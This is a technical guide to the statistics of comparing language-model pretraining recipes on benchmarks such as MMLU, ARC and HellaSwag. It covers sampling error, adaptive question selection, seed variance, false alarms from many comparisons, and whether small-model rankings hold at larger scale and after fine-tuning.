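Suppose a model would get a share p of all the questions right, and a team runs n questions chosen at random. The standard error is the typical distance between the sample's score and p:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of p. For a model with 40% accuracy, that margin is:

| Questions | Where this number comes up | 95% margin |
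|---|---|---|
| 100 | nanochat's quick approximation, per task | ±9.6 points |
| 500 | | ±4.3 points |
| 1,000 | Gu and colleagues' samples of HellaSwag and ARC-Easy | ±3.0 points |
| 1,172 | All of ARC-Challenge | ±2.8 points |
| 2,376 | All of ARC-Easy | ±2.0 points |
| 10,042 | All of HellaSwag | ±1.0 points |
| 14,042 | All of MMLU | ±0.8 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. The model's accuracy affects the margin much less. With 500 questions, the margin is 3.8 points at 25% accuracy, 4.3 at 40% and 4.0 at 70%. Madaan and colleagues compared the formula with bootstrapping, which redraws the questions many times and measures how much the score varies, and the two methods agreed.

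The margins for whole tests reflect the choice of questions. A team that runs all of MMLU knows its exact score on MMLU, and the ±0.8 describes how much that score could have differed with a different set of 14,042 questions of the same kind.

A team that only wants to estimate the score on the full test can use a smaller margin, because its sample already contains part of that test. If the full test has N questions, the team multiplies the standard error by

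√((N − n) / (N − 1))

For 500 of ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions, the factor is √(672 / 1,171) = 0.76, so the margin shrinks by about a quarter, from 4.3 points to 3.3. For 500 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, the factor is 0.98 and makes no practical difference.

These margins apply to a single score. A change between two checkpoints can be measured more precisely when both answer the same questions, because an easy sample is easy for both. Suppose a model rises from 40% to 43% on 1,000 questions by getting 65 new ones right and losing 35 it previously had right. The error in the change comes only from those 100 questions, and its margin is about 2 points. If the team had drawn a new sample for the later checkpoint, the margin would be 4.3 points, and the 3-point rise could easily be due to chance.

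The score on a fixed sample can still be a few points above or below the full-test score for the whole run, which is another reason to run published models in the team's own setup instead of copying their reported scores.

### What extra questions add

*Signal and Noise* recalculated the signal-to-noise ratio and decision accuracy of six benchmarks on random samples of different sizes. All six improved as the sample grew to about 1,000 questions, but some gained little after that.

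The choice of benchmark mattered more than the number of questions. Small models' scores on 1,000 ARC-Easy questions predicted the ranking of larger models better than their scores on all of MMLU. Scores on AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, varied more between checkpoints than scores on 300 ARC-Easy questions.

Extra questions probably bring diminishing returns because they average out near-ties that flip at random between checkpoints, but not changes in the model that affect many questions at once, such as a temporary preference for longer answers.

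### Mistakes in drawing the sample

Taking the first N questions of a file can easily give a bad sample. The script *base_eval.py* in nanochat shuffles the data first because, according to a comment in the code, "in many cases it appears ordered". If the file lists MMLU's subjects alphabetically, the first 1,000 questions cover only about seven of the 57 subjects, starting with abstract algebra. A curve on those questions can't show whether the model is learning law or history.

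A file sorted by correct answer is even worse. If the first 500 answers are all A, a model that always picks A scores 100%, and one that always picks B scores 0%. Testing programs often have an option to limit the number of questions, which is useful for checking that the program runs. Before using it for real scores, the team should find out whether the program shuffles the questions before cutting the list.

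Drawing a different sample for each run brings back the larger margin of error for changes in score. This can happen by accident even with a fixed seed, because the seed picks the same positions in the file, and the questions at those positions will change if a new version of the dataset lists them in another order. Saving the identifiers or text of the chosen questions prevents this.

A random sample of 1,000 MMLU questions has about 18 per subject, so each subject's score has a margin of error of about 23 points, which is too wide to be useful. Averaging the subject scores is also risky, because a subject with 100 questions in the full test would contribute only about seven to the sample, and those seven would count as much as the hundred or so from the largest subject. Taking the same number of questions from every subject prevents this imbalance.

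Balancing the subjects does little to reduce sampling error. If the subjects' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 40%, balancing shrinks the margin of error by only about 2%. Its main benefit is to give every subject its intended weight.

The solved examples in the prompt can also be questions from the sample if the program doesn't take them from the training questions. The model then sees a question with its answer before having to answer the same question. With five such questions in a sample of 100, a model with 40% accuracy that learns to copy the answers gains 0.05 × 60 = 3 points. The error doesn't cancel between checkpoints, because early ones may not yet be able to copy.

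### Choosing 100 questions to stand for a whole test

If some questions reveal more than others, a well-chosen sample might do better than a random one. Designers of school and university exams have a statistical method for this, called item response theory. It describes each question by its difficulty b and its discrimination a, and each test-taker, here a model, by its ability θ:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

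A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty, b, has a 50% chance of getting it right. The question's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. If b = 0 and a = 2, a model with ability −1 has a 12% chance and one with ability 1 has an 88% chance, so the question separates them well. If a = 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%. Researchers estimate a and b from many models' earlier results on the test.

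Polo and colleagues used this theory in 2024 to pick 100 representative questions from each of several benchmarks, a collection called tinyBenchmarks. Madaan and colleagues ran their ten 7-billion-parameter models on these questions. They computed plain accuracy on the 100 questions and a corrected score, which uses item response theory to estimate the result on the full test.

| Measure | Full test | 100 questions, plain accuracy | 100 questions, corrected |
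|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge: average score | 39.7% | 46.2% | 42.3% |
| ARC-Challenge: standard deviation between the ten models | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.86 |
| ARC-Challenge: monotonicity | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| HellaSwag: average score | 70.1% | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| HellaSwag: standard deviation between the ten models | 0.21 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| HellaSwag: monotonicity | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The correction brings the ARC-Challenge score closer to the true one but doesn't make either test less noisy. On the HellaSwag sample, the ten models differ about ten times as much as on the full test, although they share one recipe. A real difference between two recipes would have to be very large to stand out from this noise.

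The increase in standard deviation on HellaSwag is about what a random 100 questions would produce. If the differences between the models were independent from question to question, the standard deviation would grow by a factor of √(10,042 / 100) ≈ 10, from 0.21 to 2.1. The careful choice of questions therefore doesn't seem to have improved stability on this test. On ARC-Challenge, the same calculation predicts 2.7, but the measured value is 1.8, perhaps because some of the variation there affects many questions together.

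Madaan and colleagues also ranked 70 finished models by their scores on the 100 questions and on the full tests. In the worst case, 12% of the pairs changed order, and the changes were more common among the stronger models. That is acceptable for getting a rough idea of a new model's level, but not for choosing between similar recipes, because the pairs that change order are likely to be the ones with close scores.

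### Dropping the questions that separate models poorly

Another approach is to remove the least useful questions from the full test. Madaan and colleagues measured each question's discrimination more simply, as the correlation between whether a model answers it correctly and the model's overall score. They calculated this on 56 of their 70 models, removed up to 20% of the questions, starting with those with the lowest correlations, and checked the result on the 14 strongest models.

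The standard error fell slightly and the scores rose a little more steadily during training, but the average accuracy moved away from its value on the full test. Splitting the models at random instead of by strength helped little or not at all.

Questions that all the weaker models got wrong did not distinguish those models from one another, but they did separate the stronger ones. Questions that every strong model got right were useful only for comparing weak models. A filter tuned on finished 70-billion-parameter models could therefore remove the easy questions on which a small model first shows progress.

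*Signal and Noise* reports a more favourable result from choosing whole subjects. The researchers calculated the signal-to-noise ratio of each of MMLU's 57 subjects and built a test by adding subjects from the highest ratio down. A test of only 16 subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than all of MMLU and 2.6% higher decision accuracy. With AutoBencher, six topics were enough, and decision accuracy rose by 5%.

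The MMLU gain of 2.6 percentage points is small, about eight of the 300 pairs that the 25 corpora form. The researchers don't describe checking the 16 subjects on a separate group of models, so the improvement is probably somewhat smaller for new recipes. The sample also leaves out MMLU's other 41 subjects, which matters if a recipe is meant to improve one of them.

### Choosing questions to suit each checkpoint

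A fixed set of questions can't suit a model throughout training, because questions that are too hard at the start become too easy later. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, let the program choose the questions separately for each checkpoint. Every test starts with the same question. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the question that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. It measures this by

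information = a² × P(correct) × (1 − P(correct))

For a model with an estimated ability of 0, four questions would compare like this:

| Discrimination a | Difficulty b | P(correct) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The program would pick the question with a = 2 and b = 0. A question that is much too hard gives almost no information, however well it separates stronger models, because the program already predicts a wrong answer.

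Hofmann and colleagues estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the questions from the results of 102 pretrained models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They then tested the method on checkpoints of six other models, with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, and left out of the 102 any model from the same families. These are the results for 100 questions per test, averaged over the six models:

| Test | Variation, random sample | Variation, adaptive | Monotonicity, random sample | Monotonicity, adaptive |
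|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 10.2 | 3.3 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| HellaSwag | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| MMLU | 49.7 | 6.3 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Variation is the sum of all the ups and downs in a curve divided by its net change, so a curve that never reverses has a variation of about 1. Most of the improvement comes from choosing the questions adaptively. Using item response theory only to score a random sample of 500 questions gave a variation of 10.9 over all six benchmarks, compared with 10.2 for plain accuracy and 4.9 for the full adaptive method.

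The method also picked far fewer questions with wrong answer keys, because such questions tend to be poor at separating stronger models from weaker ones. On average, 100 adaptively chosen MMLU questions included 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 in 100 random questions.

The researchers also report that 50 adaptive questions do better than accuracy on the full benchmarks, but the evidence for this is weaker. Monotonicity was almost the same, at 0.86 for the 50 questions and 0.85 for the full tests. Variation was much lower for the 50 questions, at 6.5 against 23.8, but the full tests' figure is suspicious because a random sample of 500 questions got only 10.2. The formula for variation divides by the net change, so a few models that barely improved on a test can dominate the average.

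On a long training run, the adaptive test's ability estimate can keep rising after accuracy has stopped. Over the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions fluctuated around one level while the ability estimate kept improving. The adaptive test can stop once its estimate is precise enough to tell apart two neighbouring models on the leaderboard. For OLMo1-7B on HellaSwag, this took about 20 questions at the start of training and more than 80 midway through.

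A team with a small model faces several obstacles. The difficulty estimates come from finished models under the leaderboard's prompts, and a question's difficulty may change with the format, so a team that scores MMLU in the cloze format would probably need new estimates. The formula for P(correct) also ignores guessing. A very weak model should get about 25% of four-option questions right, but the formula gives it a chance near 0 on hard questions. And because each checkpoint gets different questions, the team can no longer see which answers changed between two checkpoints.

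Fitting one ability scale to several tests can hide a decline. Amber-6.7B gets worse during training on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But when Hofmann and colleagues tried a single scale for all six benchmarks, the model's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, so they fitted a separate scale for each test.

### Why selected samples succeed in some studies and fail in others

Polo and colleagues chose their 100 questions to reproduce a finished model's score on the full test. Hofmann and colleagues' results suggest that these questions are also fairly good at ranking models. With them, a model's rank on one test differed from its rank on another test of the same ability by 9.8 places on average, compared with 16.9 places for 100 random questions. But questions that represent the whole test well don't necessarily give a smooth curve during training. Variation between checkpoints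 was 30.5 with Polo and colleagues' questions and 19.8 with the random ones.

Using the same models to choose the questions and to judge the result can produce a gain from nothing. Suppose a model guesses on 10,000 four-option questions at two checkpoints, and a team drops every question that went from right to wrong:

| Result at the two checkpoints | Questions | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 625 | Yes |
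| Wrong, then right | 1,875 | Yes |
| Wrong both times | 5,625 | Yes |
| Right, then wrong | 1,875 | No |

On the remaining 8,125 questions, accuracy rises from 625 / 8,125 = 7.7% to 2,500 / 8,125 = 30.8%, although the model has learned nothing. At a third checkpoint, the model would score about 25% again. Real selection isn't this extreme, but the effect probably accounts for part of what the competition team Morai gained by keeping only half of MMLU.

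The adaptive method passes this check best, because the 102 models that set the difficulties don't include the six that the researchers tested. The pruning experiment also used separate models, but most of the gain disappeared. The result for the 16 subjects falls in between. The researchers sensibly chose the subjects for a purpose close to the one they judged them by, but the size of the gain still needs checking on new models.

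A good choice of questions can also go out of date as models improve. Hofmann and colleagues note that questions none of the 102 models answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't measure how a stronger model compares on them. They recommend updating the difficulty estimates regularly. A small model has the opposite problem, since the best questions for its first checkpoints may be ones that every finished model gets right.

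A team that wants to select questions should choose them using one group of training runs and check them on another, with models of about the size it plans to train. It should also keep equally many randomly chosen questions for comparison. If the selected questions don't separate the new models better than the random ones do, there is no reason to use them.

### How many questions to run

The right number depends on the smallest change that would affect a decision. Let E be that change and d the share of questions whose result differs between the two models or checkpoints. For about an 80% chance of detecting a true change of size E at the usual 95% level, a team needs roughly

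n = 8 × d / E²

| Smallest change that matters | d = 5% | d = 10% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 450 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 2 points | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 point | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |

To estimate d, the team can score two saved checkpoints on the full test and count the questions that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run usually differ on fewer questions than models trained with different recipes, so comparing recipes takes a larger sample. The formula covers only the error from the choice of questions. Scores can also vary because of random differences between training runs, and adding questions doesn't remove that variation.

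If the formula gives more questions than the test has, the team should run the whole test and accept that it can't reliably detect a change that small. With d at 10%, ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions are enough to detect a change of about 2.6 points, so there is no good reason to shorten it.

For a small model in the cloze format, a sensible default is to run both parts of ARC in full, 2,000 random questions from HellaSwag, and 36 random questions from each MMLU subject (2,052 in total). Each checkpoint then takes about 30,400 passes, a little over a quarter of what the full tests need. The team should also run the full tests on a few checkpoints spread over training, including the last, to get scores comparable with published ones and to check that the sample's curve follows the full one.

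## Deciding whether a difference between two models is real and will last

Suppose recipe B finishes its trial run 1.5 points ahead of recipe A on ARC-Challenge, with both models scored on all 1,172 questions. Recipe B may be better, or the questions may happen to suit its model, the last checkpoint may have been saved when the score was temporarily high, or the run may have started from lucky random parameters. Before the team trusts the lead, it needs to know how much scores vary between checkpoints and between runs.

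### How much two runs of one recipe differ

The ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained measure the variation between runs directly, because they differ only in the random seed that set their starting parameters. If s is the standard deviation of the ten scores, two single runs of one recipe will differ by less than

1.96 × √2 × s

about 95% of the time. The √2 comes from the fact that both runs vary. The table uses the standard deviations averaged over training, in percentage points:

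| Test | Standard deviation between runs | Gap that two single runs must exceed | 95% margin from the choice of questions, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.80 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| MMLU, lettered | 0.57 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Recipe B's 1.5-point lead on ARC-Challenge is well below the 2.2-point threshold. Two runs of the same recipe would differ by at least 1.5 points almost one time in five. On HellaSwag or cloze MMLU, a 1.5-point lead would be more than twice that benchmark's threshold.

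The lettered MMLU figure is unusual because these models were guessing. If each guess were independent, the standard deviation over 14,042 questions would be only 0.37 percentage points. The rest of the variation probably comes from letter preferences, which differ from seed to seed and affect thousands of questions at once.

Madaan and colleagues point out that seed variation is usually well below the margin from the choice of questions, and is more useful for comparing two data mixtures. Because both models answer the same questions, a team that treats every gap within the question margin as a tie will miss real differences.

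The thresholds are probably a little low because all ten models saw the same data in the same order, which isn't possible when two recipes use different data. The thresholds also come from only one size of model, and the study didn't include ARC-Easy.

Test scores can vary between repeated training runs even when the training loss is reproducible. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of model architecture, trained two designs with 50 million active parameters five times each. The loss on ordinary text had a standard deviation of at most 0.06. The average loss on the benchmark questions had a standard deviation of 0.24 for one design and 0.16 for the other, with HellaSwag again among the steadiest tests.

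### Estimating the variation from a single run

Few teams can afford ten training runs, but the variation in scores over the last few checkpoints of one run identifies the noisy benchmarks fairly well. In *Signal and Noise*, this variation accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in how much scores varied with the starting parameters, and 86% of the differences in how much they varied with data order.

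Scores can vary less between checkpoints of one run than between separate runs. A 1-billion-parameter model's ARC-Challenge scores spanned 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, since the highest and lowest of 30 random values typically lie about four standard deviations apart. Madaan and colleagues' standard deviation between runs is 0.80, twice as large. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but less variation within a run makes sense because neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all of their training.

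A team should therefore repeat its baseline recipe two or three times to find out how large a gap it needs.

### Comparing two models question by question

Here is a paired comparison with invented numbers. Two models answer the same 500 HellaSwag questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 155 | 45 |
| A wrong | 60 | 240 |

Model A scores 200 / 500 = 40% and model B scores 215 / 500 = 43%. The gain comes from the 60 questions that B alone gets right and the 45 that A alone gets right:

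gain = (60 − 45) / 500 = 3.0 points

standard error = √(60 + 45 − (60 − 45)² / 500) / 500 = √104.55 / 500 = 2.0 points

The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 7 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a small loss to a large gain. If the two models were equally good, 105 disagreements would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 45 about one time in six.

Now suppose the team runs all 10,042 HellaSwag questions, and B alone is still right on 12% and A alone on 9%. The standard error falls to 0.46 points and the interval runs from 2.1 to 3.9 points, so sampling error can no longer explain the gain.

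This calculation estimates whether model B would still beat model A on other questions of the same kind. It can't estimate whether recipe B would beat recipe A if the team trained both again, because the data contain only one model from each recipe.

A rough way to include the seeds is to add the two variances. On HellaSwag, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.21 × √2 = 0.30, so the combined standard error is

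√(0.46² + 0.30²) = 0.55 points

and the 3-point gain is still more than five times as large. On ARC-Challenge, the same rates of disagreement on 1,172 questions give a standard error of 1.3 points, and the seeds add 0.80 × √2 = 1.1. The combined figure is 1.75, so a single pair of runs would have to differ by about 3.4 points. There the same 3-point gain isn't enough. Adding the variances is slightly too cautious, because some near-ties count in both figures.

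Repeating each recipe shrinks the seed part. With k runs per recipe, the gap between the two averages has to exceed 1.96 × s × √(2 / k):

| Test | One run each | Three runs each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Extra runs bring little on the two large tests, which are already precise, but they help a good deal on ARC-Challenge.

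### What many comparisons do to false alarms

A threshold of 1.96 standard errors gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equally good recipes. With n independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a new recipe is no better than the old one and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing it ahead, the chance of at least one false win is 19% for four independent tests, 64% for 20 and 95% for the 57 subjects of MMLU. A team that looks through the MMLU subjects for one where its new recipe is ahead will therefore nearly always find one.

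Benchmark results aren't independent, since one lucky run may do well on all the science tests. This makes a comparison less likely to produce any false alarm, but more likely to produce several at once. Gains on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA from the same pair of runs can look like three confirmations when they share a single cause. Repeating the comparison with a second seed would give better evidence than adding a fourth test.

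The simplest protection is to name one main score in advance and treat the others as background. If the team wants to act on any of several tests, it can divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With four tests, each has to pass at 1.25%, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.5 standard errors.

Trying many recipes can also make noise look like a gain. Among ten equally good recipes with one run each, the best ARC-Challenge score will be about 1.5 standard deviations, or 1.2 points, above the average. If the team picked that recipe, its score would probably fall on the next run. The team should therefore retrain the winner and the baseline with new seeds and judge the size of the gain from the new scores alone. Comparing two curves at every checkpoint and stopping as soon as the favoured recipe is ahead also makes a false gain more likely.

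### Averaging over checkpoints

If the last checkpoint can catch a model at a high or low point, the average of the last few is a steadier score. With invented ARC-Challenge accuracies, in percent:

| Recipe | Five checkpoints before the end | Fourth | Third | Second | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34.1 | 34.9 | 34.0 | 34.6 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| B | 35.0 | 34.8 | 35.4 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 35.0 |

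Someone who looked only at the last checkpoint would choose A, although B was ahead at three of the other four. Averaged over all five checkpoints, B leads by half a point. This is far below the 2.2 points needed to call a difference between two single runs real, and that threshold still applies because each recipe's five scores come from the same seed.

During a run, a team can keep a moving average instead:

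new average = w × latest score + (1 − w) × previous average

With w = 0.25, a 2-point jump at one checkpoint shifts the moving average by half a point. *Signal and Noise* tested moving averages for early stopping, where a team compares partly trained models and ends the runs that look worse. The test was to predict, partway through training, which of two 1-billion-parameter models would score higher at the end. At almost every point in training, moving averages predicted this better than single checkpoints did. The average lags behind a rising score, so the two recipes should use the same w and checkpoint spacing.

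Averaging over checkpoints matters more when the effect is small compared with the noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether starting a model's training on artificial bracket sequences improves it. The study compared the gain at step 10,000 with the average gain over steps 5,000 to 10,000 in 12 pairs of models. Averaging did not change the sign of the gain in any pair on the downstream tasks. It did in five or six pairs on BLiMP, a test of grammar, so a single BLiMP checkpoint could have supported either conclusion.

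Averaging over several tests can also make a benchmark curve less noisy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that accuracy on single tasks varied considerably between checkpoints, most of all in small models. It therefore also plotted an eight-task average and bits-per-byte. The batch size that did best on these measures was usually also the best by validation loss.

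### Whether a larger model would rank the recipes the same way

A trial run is useful only if the recipe that wins it also wins at the size the team plans to train. Decision accuracy measures this as the share of recipe pairs that small and larger models rank in the same order. Guessing gives 50%. Decision accuracy equals (τ + 1) / 2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

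In *Signal and Noise*, the 25 corpora form 300 pairs. This is how many of them change order between models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters:

| Test | Pairs that reverse, accuracy | Pairs that reverse, bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 77 | 14 |
| ARC-Challenge | 50 | 15 |
| MMLU | 33 | 24 |
| Social IQA | 135 | 60 |
| Average of 30 tests | 69 | 49 |

When models are scored by accuracy, the average of all 30 tests does worse than MMLU alone. The 30 include maths problems on which models of this size score close to zero. On GSM8K's word problems, the small models' order was right for only 46% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Adding tests to an average helps only if each one carries some signal at the size of the trial models.

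The signal-to-noise ratio explains only about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between tests, so a team with runs at two model sizes should measure decision accuracy directly.

Averaging the last checkpoints also helps here, but only a little. With models of 60 million parameters and bits-per-byte scores, averaging at both model sizes raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% for the 30-test average and from 92.4% to 94.0% for HellaSwag. Accuracy rose by 0.1 points for ARC-Challenge and MMLU and fell by 0.1 points for ARC-Easy. Bits-per-byte scores are already smooth, so there was little noise to remove.

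Decision accuracy counts every reversal equally, even though choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal corpora does almost no harm. Some of these pairs would probably reverse if the researchers trained the same 1-billion-parameter models again. The figures therefore somewhat overstate the harm from wrong choices. But they also overstate how well small models predict the results of a full training run, because the step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is short compared with the step to a full run.

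The better of two small models may not stay ahead at larger scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on three data mixtures. The mixture rich in fine-tuning data (example requests with replies) had the best average over 13 benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, and the one rich in web text had the worst. But when the report extrapolated the training curves and converted the predicted losses into benchmark scores, the mixture rich in fine-tuning data came last on 11 of the 13. Nobody can tell which ranking was right without training a large model on each mixture. It is plausible, though, that fine-tuning data teaches a small model to handle test questions early, an advantage that a larger model wouldn't need.

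In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference works. They compared mixtures containing FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for educational text, with mixtures built on the less filtered RefinedWeb. On science tests, which include both parts of ARC, the FineWeb-Edu models scored 2.1 points higher at the smaller size and 2.5 points higher at the larger. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, they scored 5.0 points higher at the smaller size but 4.4 points lower at the larger.

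The science result is reassuring, and the reversal is less worrying than it looks. One of the four sentence tests has only 56 questions and another has 277, so a few answers can change the average. The two groups of mixtures also used different collections of code, so the web text may not account for the whole difference.

### Whether pretraining scores predict quality after fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually train the model on example requests and good replies (supervised fine-tuning), and often use reinforcement learning too. These stages might change which pretraining recipe performs better.

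Fan and colleagues fine-tuned all of their models on the same instruction data and correlated each test's accuracy before and after, across the nine mixtures. A correlation of 1 means that the gaps between mixtures kept their proportions. With nine mixtures, a correlation is imprecise, so the last column adds an approximate 95% interval:

| Test | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters | Interval at 1 billion |
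|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.11 to 0.94 |

The correlation averaged about 0.5 across all 20 tests at the smaller size and 0.6 at the larger. It was poor for some tests, such as WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences and had a correlation of −0.43 at 1 billion parameters. The study didn't include MMLU.

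HellaSwag is the most dependable of the three by this measure, but a model's HellaSwag score before fine-tuning mainly predicts its HellaSwag score afterwards. Fan and colleagues found that mixtures that raised the score on one common-sense test often lowered scores on others in the same group. A recipe that wins on HellaSwag is therefore likely to keep its lead there, but it may not make the better chatbot.

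The average probability that a model gave to its chosen answer became less consistent before and after fine-tuning as models grew, with the correlation falling from 0.66 at 240 million parameters to 0.41 at 1 billion. The same correlation for accuracy rose, which is one more reason to give accuracy more weight as the trial models grow.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*) compared 61 published models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, including HellaSwag and both parts of ARC. They fine-tuned each model on a benchmark's training questions before testing it on that benchmark. Without fine-tuning, the average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, which means that both put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. With fine-tuning, the correlation rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs. Much of the disagreement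 between benchmarks seems to come from how well a model's training data prepared it for each kind of question.

They also measured how well the untuned models predicted Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv text written in 2025. For base models, the resulting ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of 0.78. For models that were already instruction-tuned, the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests that loss on fresh text is a good indicator of a base model's potential. However, the smallest model has 70 million parameters, and almost any sensible measure would rank it below one with 14 billion, so the finding is much weaker evidence about two recipes at the same size.

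Two models of the same size sometimes swap order after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that keeps the parameters small during training. A 1-billion-parameter model with the OLMo 2 design had a slightly lower pretraining loss with a weight decay of 0.1 (2.609) than with 0.3 (2.621), but the 0.3 version was noticeably better after fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found something similar for the learning rate, which teams normally reduce towards the end of a run. Reducing it gave lower loss and slightly better test scores after 2 trillion tokens, but models trained at a constant learning rate were often as good or better once fine-tuned.

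Both results concern training settings, whereas Fan and colleagues varied the data. Settings that help a model fit its pretraining text closely may also make it harder to change afterwards. A team that chooses settings by base-model scores alone should be especially careful.

Fine-tuning can also change the order of checkpoints. *No Second Run* (2026) ranked 23 pretraining checkpoints before and after the same small amount of fine-tuning, and the two rankings weren't interchangeable. The researchers had first checked the procedure on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parameters for each token). One epoch of fine-tuning on its base version gave a usable approximation of the finished model.

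Some of that reshuffling may have other causes. The tests changed along with the models, since the ranking before fine-tuning averaged 22 benchmarks and the one after it used benchmarks meant for finished models. The researchers also fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, and they warn against reading much into small differences between neighbours.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found a checkpoint that was a better base for fine-tuning than later ones. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, well ahead of the one from 4.9 trillion and also ahead of the final one. The researchers had picked it using their own small tests, and it remained the best after they sampled more checkpoints nearby. So even when a base model's scores are still rising, the latest checkpoint isn't guaranteed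 to be the best one to fine-tune.

Models that score about the same after fine-tuning can still respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches from one partly trained model and gave each a different final 500 million tokens, at most 1% of what the model had already been trained on. After identical fine-tuning, the branches scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general ability. The same further training then produced very different results across branches, both with a method that learns from preferred answers and with reinforcement learning. The researchers recommend reporting the last data a model was trained on before fine-tuning.

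One possible explanation is that models differ in how easily small changes improve them. *Neural Thickets* (2026) measures this by adding random noise to a model's parameters many times and counting how often the score rises by a chosen margin. This share, called the solution density, grew with model size. That trend can't predict which of two equally large models will respond better to fine-tuning, but a team could measure the solution density of both.

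The order did hold in *Before They Can Solve* (2026), which fine-tuned three base models with one recipe and tested them on repairing bugs in real software. The models finished in the same order as their publicly reported scores, and in the order that three tests had predicted before fine-tuning. This is weak evidence, because a random order of three models would match one time in six. The researchers built the three tests from records of agents doing the same kind of work. When a team knows what it will fine-tune the model to do, a test close to that work is probably a better guide than MMLU.

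The evidence supports using HellaSwag and ARC-Easy to discard clearly worse data recipes early, but not using MMLU, ARC or HellaSwag to make the final choice between two close ones. To make that choice, the team should fine-tune both models in the same way, ideally with two or three seeds, and compare them on tests that resemble the intended use.

### A decision rule written before the runs

Like the prompt and the length correction, the rule for declaring a winner should be fixed before training. The example is for a team comparing a baseline with one new data recipe, using trial models of about 1 billion parameters:

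| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Main score | Average cloze accuracy on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, equally weighted |
| Checkpoints | Average of the last five, at the same token counts for both recipes |
| Runs | Three per recipe, each with its own starting parameters and data order |
| Smallest useful gain | 1 point |
| Margin of error | 2.78 × s × √(2/3), where s is the standard deviation between runs of one recipe |
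| Other tests | HellaSwag and bits-per-byte, as warnings only |
| Confirmation | Both recipes again at a larger size, then the same short fine-tuning for both |

The factor is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because the team estimates s from only six runs. If s is 0.4 points, the margin is 0.9. A lead of 1.3 points passes because it exceeds both the margin and the smallest useful gain. A lead of 0.6 points counts as a tie, so the team keeps the baseline or takes whichever recipe is cheaper.

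The rule should also cover ties. Adding runs until the new recipe pulls ahead would bring back the false alarms, so the team can allow itself one extra round of runs, fix its size in advance, and accept the result. If the new recipe passes but HellaSwag falls by more than its margin, the team should look for a cause, such as too little ordinary prose in the data, before training at the larger size.

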